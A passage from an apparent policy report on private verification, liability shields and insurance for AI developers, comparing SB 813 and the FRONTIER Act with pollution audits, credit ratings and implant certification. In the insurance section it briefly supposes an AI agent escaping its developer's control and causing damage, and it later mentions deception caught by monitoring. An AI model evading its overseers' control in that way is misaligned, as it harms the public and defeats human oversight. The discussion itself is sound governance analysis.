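This immunity doesn't cover the patient's case, because one person's injury is far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. She could therefore sue a careless verifier under ordinary state law, and she might succeed. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had endorsed the shoes with its seal.

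Oddly, this means the same verifier could have to pay for careless work that led to one patient's injury but not for equally careless work that led to a massacre.

### Compensation and deterrence

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the March 2025 defense mainly because it would leave injured people to bear losses that weren't their fault. It called the defense "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that runs self-driving cars with certified software. The company notices serious safety problems but keeps the cars on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The only penalty in the bill was that the MRO might lose its designation.

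The committee suggested that the family might have been able to sue the attorney general for designating the MRO. This seems unlikely, because California law generally protects public bodies from suits over their licensing decisions.

A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy made a similar argument about an armed drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The coalition pointed out that the developer would be protected from lawsuits even if the MRO had already started to withdraw the certificate. The example is strange, but the same timing problem could arise whenever a verifier finds a fault and takes a few weeks to act on it.

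The committee's other main objection was that the defense would weaken the incentive to be careful. A company that might have to pay for accidents has a reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. Without that liability, it may do only what the certificate requires, which the committee called a "check-the-box" approach. Companies using certified AI would even have a reason not to investigate, because only intentional misconduct would defeat the protection. For example, it would be hard to accuse a hospital of intentionally causing errors in its records if it had never looked for them.

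In the patient's case, releasing the fix early costs the developer $100,000 and prevents $300,000 of expected harm. If an injured patient has a 60% chance of suing and winning, the developer's expected liability is $180,000, so it releases the fix. If a certificate lowers that chance to 50%, the expected liability falls to $150,000, and the developer still releases it. The decision changes only when the chance drops below one in three. Treating the certificate as evidence might therefore weaken the developer's incentive only slightly, while the March 2025 defense would have removed it.

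But the committee gave no measurements to support its reasoning, and liability often deters less than this example assumes. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined 1984 records from New York hospitals, estimated that fewer than 2% of injuries caused by negligence led to a malpractice claim. With a 2% chance of having to pay, the developer's expected liability would be $6,000, and it would hold back the fix with or without a certificate. People with severe brain damage are much more likely to sue than most patients, so the chance of having to pay would be higher here. Still, many injured people would never find out that an AI agent had changed their records.

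Verifiers can insist on a fix before anyone is hurt, which is a good reason to have them but not a good reason to take away the right to sue. The threat of a lawsuit gives the developer some reason to deal with every fault, including those the verifier didn't test for and those customers report after the verifier has left.

### Who decides what reasonable care means

The March 2025 text would also have let private organizations decide what the law required of developers. MROs were to certify that developers had exercised "heightened care", but the bill didn't define the term, so each MRO would have decided what it meant and whether a developer had met it. Certification would then have stopped injured people from suing, even though they would have had no say in the process and might not have known about it. The coalition objected that legislators were delegating this power without clear enough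 instructions.

Supporters could point out that courts already let private groups shape the law of negligence. In malpractice cases, doctors' customary practice largely determines what counts as reasonable care. But the patient's lawyer can call experts to dispute what that practice is and whether the doctor followed it. Under the March 2025 text, a plaintiff could have disputed only whether the certificate was valid.

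The Consumer Attorneys of California saw no need for a new defense. Courts do decide what reasonable care requires in all sorts of cases, but AI may be harder than most. AI companies have few settled customs for a court to look at, and experts disagree about which tests matter. A trial might take place three years after the injury, when nobody uses the model any more and safety methods have changed. Jurors also know the accident happened, which can make the fault look more obvious than it was.

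These difficulties could hurt careful developers and, indirectly, patients. Suppose a well-made agent still injures ten patients a year, with damages of $3 million each. If every patient sued and juries wrongly blamed the developer in 20% of the cases, the developer would pay $6 million a year. A developer that earned $5 million a year from the agent would withdraw it, and hospitals might go back to clerks who make more mistakes.

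Supporters of the 2025 bill emphasized this kind of uncertainty. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote to the committee that AI needed "legal and regulatory clarity" to be widely adopted. The California Legislature's draft stated that reducing the risk of litigation encourages investment. Pillsbury called the defense a "certification shield" and suggested that companies include it in their legal and insurance planning.

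The shield would have given developers certainty, but it would have protected careless developers as well as careful ones. The enacted law, by contrast, does little to help developers plan, because they can't predict how much weight a jury will give an audit that is merely "relevant".

The committee favored keeping liability for carelessness while giving responsible companies clear standards, and a legislature could do both with a better presumption. It could require clear and convincing evidence from the patient only for risks the verifier had tested. It could also withdraw the protection if the developer had known about a fault and not dealt with it promptly. A careful developer could then largely predict its liability. The patient in the hospital case would still have a strong claim, because the developer had known about the fault for six weeks.

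### Compliance defenses for other products

For most products, following a safety rule helps a manufacturer in court but doesn't settle the case. Federal law on car safety, for example, states that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability. Courts take a similar view of private standards and industry custom. In a 1932 case, a storm sank barges whose tugboats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners had installed radios, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. California's enacted SB 813 takes much the same approach to AI audits.

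Makers of some medical devices get much stronger protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review, which took the agency about 1,200 hours per device. In 1996 the court had allowed suits over devices that went through a lighter review, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether a device was similar to one already on sale.

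This comparison doesn't favor the March 2025 version of SB 813. In the stronger category, a government agency had studied the particular device and decided it was safe and effective enough to sell. Under SB 813, the attorney general would have approved the MRO's plan but might never have looked at the hospital's agent. A thorough assessment by a good MRO could take more than 1,200 hours, but the bill didn't guarantee one.

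Even thorough government review doesn't always protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. In 2009 the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue the maker of a nausea drug for inadequate warnings, although the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label. The Court ruled this way partly because the company could learn about new dangers after approval and strengthen the label on its own. AI developers are in a similar position because they receive complaints and can update their products long after a verifier has finished its review.

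Several states have passed stronger defenses. Since 2003, Texas has presumed that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. An injured person can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. Michigan went further in 1995 and barred most suits over federally approved drugs, but it repealed the law in 2023. The effect of such laws on safety is much harder to determine than their effect on lawsuits, because companies sell the same products in states with and without them.

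The federal program for childhood vaccine injuries is the best model for compensating victims who would otherwise get nothing. Since 1988 it has paid people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents funds the program, and in return manufacturers face far fewer lawsuits. A similar fund for certified AI could have paid for the patient's care even if the developer had a complete defense. It would be harder to run, because AI can cause many more kinds of harm and officials would have to decide which to cover. But without a fund, the injured person bears the loss whenever legal protection defeats a valid claim. No version of SB 813 creates such a fund, and neither does Connecticut's pilot.

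## Who pays the verifier, and the conflict of interest

In both Fathom's voluntary scheme and the compulsory one in the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks a licensed verifier and pays it. A verifier that finds too many problems can lose the client to a more forgiving competitor. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, calls this a key design flaw.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, argues that competition gives private verifiers an incentive to please the developers they judge, because those developers are their customers. Supporters argue that competition keeps verifiers' standards high and that verifiers know the technology better than officials do. Instead of relying on verifiers, Weil would make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it.

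Suppose two licensed verifiers each charge $2 million a year. Before certifying a companion chatbot, the strict one would require $6 million of fixes and the lenient one $2 million. The developer saves $4 million by choosing the lenient verifier, and the strict one couldn't win the contract even by working for free. A strict certificate might be worth the extra cost if schools or insurers could tell the two apart, but both would have the same legal effect. Even without bribes, verifiers have a reason to be lenient, because developers can ask several of them how they would test the product before signing a contract, and verifiers will notice which answers win business.

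The threat of losing its license pushes a verifier the other way, because it would then lose every client rather than one. Let *d* be the extra chance of losing a client by being strict with it, *q* the chance that officials catch the verifier being lenient and revoke its license, and *N* the number of equally valuable clients. Leniency toward one client pays if

*q* < *d* / *N*

Suppose a client is 30 percentage points more likely to leave if its verifier is strict. For a verifier with 200 clients, leniency is profitable only if officials have less than a 0.15% chance of catching it. For a verifier with two clients, about what the frontier market could support, the threshold is 15%. Frontier verifiers are therefore harder to keep honest than large audit firms, and officials are also less likely to catch their mistakes.

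When Fathom compared federal proposals in June 2026, it ranked OpenAI's lowest on independence because developers would hire their own auditors without licensing or rules on financial independence. Fathom's design adds those protections but still lets the developer choose and pay the verifier. Fathom leaves open whether there should be a single verifier or a competitive market. A single verifier would stop developers from shopping around, but officials would have no other verifier to compare it with.

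### Jobs, access and donors

A developer can reward a friendly verifier in ways other than direct payment. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that test AI, published an open letter in September 2026 about the evaluators that companies were promising to embed. Under the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a frontier company may not own or govern its evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator may not accept any reward that depends on its findings.

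Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticized the forum, thinks these rules don't address the main ways a developer can influence an evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in the forum's longer standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In one hypothetical example, a company offers an evaluator four times his salary while he is still assessing the company. The standard also can't stop a developer from withholding future access, which matters more than money to a group whose whole purpose is to study frontier models.

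METR depends on Anthropic for access, yet its October review sharply criticized the company's risk report, which is evidence against the simplest version of this criticism. But outsiders can't see the criticisms an evaluator decided not to make. A legal right of access, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help because a verifier could keep working without staying on good terms with the developer, at least until the developer could replace it.

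Charitable funding doesn't fully solve the problem either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between the forum's members, AI companies and donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of AI safety. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, has a similar mix of supporters. According to Fortune (2026), it had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million by January. Its donors included current and former employees of frontier developers, a company that insures AI risks, and Fathom. Such employees may want more accountability, as Brundage says, but some probably also own shares in those developers. Disclosure would let readers judge these conflicts, but Bak-Coleman complains that the forum's standard doesn't require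 donors to reveal their stakes in AI companies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether inspectors are biased when the firms they inspect pay them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial on 473 of these plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

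For the other half, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as incompetence. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't. Many of them worked in both groups, so the same people reported more truthfully under the new incentives. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

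Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, gets the main number wrong. It reports that audits were 80% more likely to be falsely favorable when the factory chose and paid the auditor. If the new system cut false reports by 80%, they were five times as likely under the old one.

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. So it doesn't prove that random assignment works without repeat checks, or that pooled payment works if plants still choose their auditors.

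The result applies well to the self-harm chatbot, because a second team could grade the same conversations, or run thousands of new ones, and find out whether the verifier had undercounted failures. It applies less well to catastrophic risk. The engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but a second team assessing whether a model could help with a biological weapon would still have to rely on judgment. Frontier verifiers would also have much more to lose from a public scandal than an obscure pollution auditor, so they are unlikely to invent results. They are more likely to choose an easier test or resolve doubtful judgments in the client's favor, and that kind of misconduct would be much harder to prove.

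### Credit ratings and breast implants

Credit ratings resemble frontier verification more closely, because a few large clients bought judgments about complicated products that few outsiders understood. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. We can't tell from that figure how much the conflict of interest contributed, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

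Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers, but after S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where we would expect a conflict of interest to matter most.

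More competition seems to have made corporate ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, from the mid-1990s. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

Competition doesn't always lower standards. When S&P began rating insurance companies in a market that A.M. Best had dominated, Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that S&P demanded more than A.M. Best for a similar rating. Strong insurers paid for the harder test to distinguish themselves from weaker companies with the same A.M. Best grade. A strict AI verifier could attract safe developers in the same way, but only if certificates came in grades or buyers knew which verifiers were strict. Otherwise, developers would have little reason to pay for a harder test.

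The rating agencies had another conflict that the FRONTIER Act could reproduce. They told banks how to structure a security to get the rating the banks wanted, and then gave it that rating. Under the July 2026 text, a verifier would judge fixes it had recommended, so it would be reluctant to report that a filter it had suggested doesn't work. A different verifier should check the most important fixes.

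The scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, was more about access. European law required PIP to hire a private certifier, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women received its implants.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP could hide the silicone. TÜV never tested the implants or examined the purchasing records, which might have revealed the fraud. French government inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010 after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but they had to act on evidence of a problem.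 Later European rules require a surprise visit at least once every five years.

PIP deceived its certifier, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat case that payment corrupts judgment. But a certifier that bills by the day and competes on price has little reason to do expensive checks that the law doesn't require and the client doesn't want. Some certifiers were also too accommodating. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with known dangerous flaws, and a Czech certifier was willing to approve it.

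An AI developer could deceive a verifier more easily than PIP deceived TÜV, for example by supplying a safer version of the model for testing. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers the records and access they need to catch this, but only "on request", which could give a dishonest developer time to prepare. Verifiers should be able to draw a random sample of the model's actual conversations on a day the developer doesn't know in advance.

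### A model of how to pay verifiers

*Both eyes open*, a 2023 paper by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The-Anh Han, examines what kind of payment would make private regulators do good work. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. The players are 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators, which correspond to the verifiers in this report. A government sets the payments and can force every company to work with a regulator.

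The verifiers move first. A high-quality verifier spends one unit on good tests and catches an unsafe company with probability *h*, while a low-quality verifier spends nothing and catches nobody. The companies can see which kind they face. Some companies always develop AI safely, some never do, and others, called conditional players, develop it safely only if their verifier is high-quality.

Two companies race to bring out a new AI system. The prize is worth *v* per period of a race at safe speed. Safety precautions cost *c*. A company that skips them works *s* times as fast, but it avoids disaster only with probability *p*. If we assume that a verifier stops any unsafe company it catches, the average payoffs are:

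| Company's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *v*/2 − *c* | *hv* − *c* |
| Unsafe | *p*(1 − *h*)*sv* | *p*(1 − *h*²)*sv*/2 |

Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100. Being safe costs 1, while cutting corners brings a speed advantage of 1.5 but only a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. If the verifier is useless, a company facing a safe rival earns 90 by cutting corners and 49 by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 45 by cutting corners and loses 1 by being safe. Both companies therefore cut corners and earn 45 each, although they would each earn 49 if both were safe. If the verifier catches 60% of unsafe companies, cutting corners earns 36 against a safe rival and about 29 against an unsafe one, while being safe earns 49 and 59. With these numbers, both companies choose safety whenever the detection rate is above about 46%.

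The verifier decides whether to spend the unit. The government could pay it a flat fee, a bounty for each violation caught, or what *Both eyes open* calls a vigilant incentive, which is paid unless the government finds that the verifier missed a violation it should have caught. The table gives the verifier's profit per company when the payment is 3 units, the companies are conditional players, and the government discovers every miss.

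| Payment rule | Good verifier, so companies are safe | Poor verifier, so companies are unsafe | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 | Poor |
| Bounty | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | Poor |
| Vigilant incentive | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | Good |

A bounty, which pays the verifier only for the violations it catches, fails because a good verifier deters violations and then earns nothing. The verifier goes out of business or stops investing, and companies start committing violations again. Bova and colleagues warn that governments could easily adopt bounties by mistake, since paying only for results looks efficient. The vigilant incentive instead rewards the verifier for the violations it prevents.

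The vigilant incentive depends on the government finding out what verifiers missed. If the government discovers a miss with probability *q* and the payment is *g*, a poor verifier earns *g*(1 − *q*) and a good one earns *g* − 1, so good work is more profitable only if *gq* is greater than 1. With a payment of 3, the government must discover more than a third of the misses. If it discovers only 5%, the payment must exceed 20. Larger payments can also encourage strict verification where the risk is low and slow down useful products.

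The model also leaves out the main problem with developers hiring their own verifiers, which is that a company can leave a good verifier for a poor one. The model assigns each company a verifier, so companies can't switch. If they could, the government's payment would also have to make up for the clients a good verifier loses. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't provide evidence about real companies, but its point about bounties is convincing. Revoking the license of a verifier that misses serious problems works much like a vigilant incentive, and it also depends on officials being able to find what the verifier missed.

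### Changing who chooses and who pays

California's law bans fees that depend on what the auditor finds. This prevents the crudest deal, in which a developer pays only if it passes. But even a verifier paid the same fee for either result has a reason to avoid a bad report, because the client may hire someone else next year.

Assigning verifiers to developers addresses the conflict of interest directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign each audit. An auditor could be strict without losing a client, because the developer wouldn't have chosen it. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, want a neutral intermediary partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to leave federal agencies more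 exposed to political pressure. Choosing randomly among qualified auditors would protect against that pressure better than letting an official decide.

Because the clearinghouse's fees would be voluntary, a developer that disliked its auditor could stop taking part. Assignment fits a compulsory scheme for frontier developers much better. With three verifiers and six developers, a purely random draw might send a cybersecurity firm to judge biological risks, so officials should draw only from firms with the right expertise and no conflicts. They could also let a developer reject one name without giving a reason, as parties to an arbitration often can. This would be a bigger drawback in a small market, where rejecting one of three firms removes a third of the choice.

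The companies involved would probably resist a system that assigned verifiers, judging by what happened with credit ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64–35 to have a board assign rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. Congress replaced that plan with a study in the final law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted an assignment system.

Under pooled funding, developers don't pay their own verifiers directly. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field. A 1% levy on the AI spending of six companies that each spent $3.3 billion a year would raise about $200 million annually. But if each developer still chose its verifier, verifiers would have an incentive to be lenient in order to be chosen. The companies also shouldn't control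 the fund, because they would then collectively employ the verifiers. A compulsory fee that the government collects, like the one that finances the US audit regulator, avoids both problems if officials also assign the work.

Repeat checks make leniency easier to catch. Suppose officials have a second verifier redo one assessment in five, and the second verifier finds a serious omission 80% of the time. A lenient verifier then has a 16% chance of getting caught, just above the 15% needed to deter a firm with two clients in the earlier example. The July FRONTIER Act text lets the Under Secretary order such checks but doesn't require any. Officials should choose some of them at random, as in Gujarat, because if they order checks only after complaints, a verifier knows its work won't be rechecked as long as nobody complains.

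Rotation limits how much a verifier can gain by pleasing one client. US law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and European law generally requires a new audit firm after ten. A better rule for AI would be a fixed three-year appointment that the developer could neither end early nor renew. The verifier would then have nothing more to gain from that client, except perhaps jobs for its staff. The drawback is that each change of verifier would lose knowledge of the developer's systems. If a new verifier needed six months to understand them, that would take up a sixth of its term, although the outgoing verifier could shorten this by handing over its files.

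The threat of losing a license is still necessary, but by itself it is a weak remedy for a firm with few clients. Professional discipline would add a personal risk, because a tester who could lose a career over a dishonest report has a reason to resist a boss who wants to keep the client. Partnership on AI recommends public registers of AI assurance professionals, complaints procedures, published disciplinary outcomes and, once enough coverage is available, mandatory professional liability insurance. But that insurance would do little about catastrophes if Congress also made verifiers almost immune from suit.

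For frontier developers, the most promising combination is to assign verifiers to them, fund the verifiers through a compulsory levy, and repeat a random sample of the checks. This comes close to the Gujarat design. It would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped for, but verifiers could still compete to win licenses and to get more of the assigned work by finding problems that others had missed, which is better than competing to please developers.

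### Insurers with their own money at risk

Under Weil's alternative, developers would still shop around for their insurers and pay them. But an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting harm, while a lenient verifier loses nothing unless officials act. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected cost is $10 million a year, so an insurer that wins the business by charging $5 million loses $5 million a year on average.

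*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that insurers have often acted as private regulators. It cites insurers that paid for electrical standards, developed crash ratings for cars and inspected factories. Insurers can demand precautions before selling coverage, charge careless customers more and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. Cristian Trout is a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI risks. Trout did the research before joining AIUC, but the company would benefit from the policies the paper supports.

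In one of Trout's examples, insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious nuclear accident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. The insurers were much closer, despite having very little data. This is encouraging for the use of insurers to assess rare disasters, but serious accidents were so rare that luck could have made either estimate look better or worse than it was.

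Underwriters Laboratories, which Fathom compares with IVOs, started with money from fire insurers. This suggests a way to combine insurance and verification for everyday products. An insurer that covers a companion chatbot could choose the verifier and pay its fee, and it would want an accurate assessment because it would pay the claims. Something similar already happens in business software. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, published in Transformer, reports that smaller AI vendors buy insurance to win corporate customers, and that insurers make them install safeguards first. The article was written by people who work for an AI insurer, and it acknowledges that nobody yet has sophisticated models of the risks of frontier systems.

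Verifiers need customers, and insurers might have just as much need for verification. Freedman and Hadfield point out in Fortune (2026) that outsiders have no independent way to tell frontier companies with excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. Without one, an insurer can set premiums only by rough signs such as a company's size. Trout thinks even crude premiums would help, because a company would pay more as it deployed AI more widely. But they don't reward a developer for being careful.

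Insurance also works only if companies can be held liable, since a company that can't lose a lawsuit has nothing to insure. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California advisory group that insurance alone wouldn't make companies bear the costs they impose on others. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have undermined insurance as a safety incentive, because certification would have defeated most claims that an insurer might have to pay. A state that wants both verifiers and insurers to improve safety shouldn't let certification protect companies that much in court.

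Even where liability exists, an insurer cares about the claims it pays rather than the harm people suffer, and lawyers can sometimes reduce claims more cheaply than engineers can. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout proposes compulsory disclosure and strict liability for catastrophes, under which victims wouldn't have to prove negligence.

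Insurers can also be wrong for a long time without noticing. In the example of the $5 million policy, the insurer has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. By then it would have collected $50 million in premiums, its managers would probably have received bonuses, and competitors would be under pressure to match its price. Insurers of frontier AI would find it as hard as officials do to learn from clean records. They have a stronger reason to try, but only if the law makes them hold enough capital to pay for a disaster.

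### When nobody will sell the insurance

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In January 2026, a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard insurance forms introduced exclusions for generative AI. *Morningstar DBRS Links AI Failures to Credit Ratings* (Mills, 2026) reports that by July, about 2,370 filings to use the exclusions were in force across 49 states. According to another article in Tech Policy Press, companies may have to bear these risks themselves, although they are hard to quantify. Trout adds that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough coverage for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face.

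AI may still be insurable despite these exclusions. When insurers remove AI from their general policies, specialists can cover it instead, and AIUC and several other start-ups are trying to do so. Cyber insurance began in a similar way. The Institute for Law & AI explains that early cyber insurers struggled because companies hid most attacks, so most policies at first covered only data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports could help AI insurers in the same way if the government shared enough details.

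But an insurance mandate gives insurers a veto over anyone they won't cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which can't unload at most major ports without liability insurance. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to insurance, Iran's exports fell sharply. If Congress required frontier developers to carry $50 billion of coverage and nobody sold it, the law would shut them down, though Congress would more likely cut the requirement to whatever insurers were willing to offer.

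A low insurance requirement would barely change the incentives of the largest developers. In the earlier example, a safeguard against a $1 trillion disaster was worth $10 billion a year to the public but only $2 billion to the shareholders of a $200 billion company. A $10 billion insurance policy would raise the most that private parties could lose to $210 billion, and the safeguard's private value to $2.1 billion. The same policy would change incentives far more at a start-up worth $1 billion that could cause $10 billion in harm, because nearly all of that loss would otherwise fall on the victims.

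Weil acknowledged this limit in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), where he described some harms as practically non-compensable. Nobody could sue after human extinction or a disaster that destroyed the legal system, and no plausible insurance policy could pay the $10 trillion owed for a million deaths at $10 million each.

Weil proposes charging developers for these risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $1 million of damage, the court would also ask how likely the same failure was to kill millions and add a penalty for that risk. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe while it could still pay. But juries would have to estimate a risk that experts can't agree on. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times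 the compensation, and a $9 million penalty wouldn't worry a frontier developer. Legislatures might be able to write a different rule, but California and Connecticut haven't tried.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favors an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers couldn't use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a parent gains nothing from an honest check by its own subsidiary. In a mutual, OpenAI would lose money if Anthropic caused a disaster, and vice versa. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) makes a similar proposal, in which the mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. Dattani co-founded AIUC and sits on METR's board, an example of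 how few people are designing these institutions.

Unlike verification, a mutual insurer would give developers a financial reason to care about one another's mistakes. But it would have very few members. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors compete fiercely, and each would hesitate to show the others how a model had failed. They would also share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet, especially if most of a disaster's cost would fall on people outside the mutual. American nuclear operators, whose arrangements inspired the idea, share a pool of about $16 billion for accidents, which would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion AI disaster.

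The government could cover the rest, as it did for part of terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed that developers of the most powerful models pay the government a compulsory fee based on their risk, and that the government pay victims when losses exceed what private insurance can bear. But to set each fee, officials would have to judge how dangerous the developer was, and they would probably hire someone very like a licensed verifier to do that. Trout also concedes that the scheme couldn't cover existential risks, because a government couldn't pay for those either.

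## Private verifiers compared with government inspectors

Officials could avoid the conflict of interest over fees by inspecting frontier developers themselves. Governments often use private inspectors because their own staff can't check everything. Under FedRAMP, for example, private assessors examine the cloud services that federal agencies want to use. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan points out that this reason is weak for frontier AI, which has only about five developers. Khan was reviewing OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, but the point applies to any law that creates private verifiers for frontier models.

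Khan argues that a government team could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent, since developers wouldn't be paying it. The claim about independence is convincing, although government inspectors could still hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. The current bills don't support the claim about speed, since government evaluation and private verification could start equally late. Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which would use government evaluators, would take 18 months to start. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would give officials about six months to write licensing rules, and the largest developers up to a year after the first license to hire a private verifier.

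A state that inspected everyday AI products itself would have to test thousands of chatbots, hiring tools and medical systems. Connecticut's consumer protection department couldn't do that with its own staff. Delegating this work to private inspectors is hard to avoid, so the choice between public and private inspectors mostly concerns frontier models.

### What each kind of inspector does better

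Private verifiers can pay more than the government. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, far below what a frontier developer offers an experienced researcher. OpenAI's blueprint would give special hiring powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, but Khan notes that these would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap.

Congress could close the pay gap between government inspectors and private-sector specialists. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Half of that would pay for 100 specialists at $500,000 each, or 20 for each of five developers. The obstacle is the limit on federal pay rather than the total cost. Some experts will also accept lower pay to work in public service. Britain's AI Security Institute,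 a government body, has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Several private verifiers might also try different methods, so one could catch what another missed. Fathom emphasizes this advantage, but two or three verifiers with one or two clients each would learn little from one another. A government team would inspect all five developers, so it would notice if one company's monitoring caught a kind of deception that another's missed. A private verifier might never see both systems.

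Government inspectors can also have legal powers that lawmakers rarely give private firms, such as ordering people to testify or seeking a warrant. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would have a right to see a developer's records, but if the developer refused, the verifier would have to ask government lawyers to enforce that right.

Access to classified information is another advantage of government inspectors. If an intelligence agency learned that a terrorist group was trying an unusual method of making a nerve agent, government inspectors could check whether frontier models help with that method, while a private verifier might not know it existed. But Khan warns that the security clearances and arrangements for sharing such information with model evaluators don't yet exist in usable form, even within the government. Private firms can also hold clearances, as defense contractors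 do, so this advantage depends on who sets up those arrangements first.

Supporters of private verification also hope to keep politics out of technical judgments. Charlie Bullock, who writes about AI law, doubts that the Commerce Department would make oversight a priority, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Inspectors under a skeptical secretary might become less inclined to find problems.

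Licensing private verifiers gives only limited protection against political interference. Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes licenses. A secretary who wanted weak oversight could choose an Under Secretary who licensed lenient firms. The better protection is that state attorneys general could sign up to receive the verifiers' reports. Once officials in several states had read a report, a secretary could not keep it secret the way they could an internal memo.

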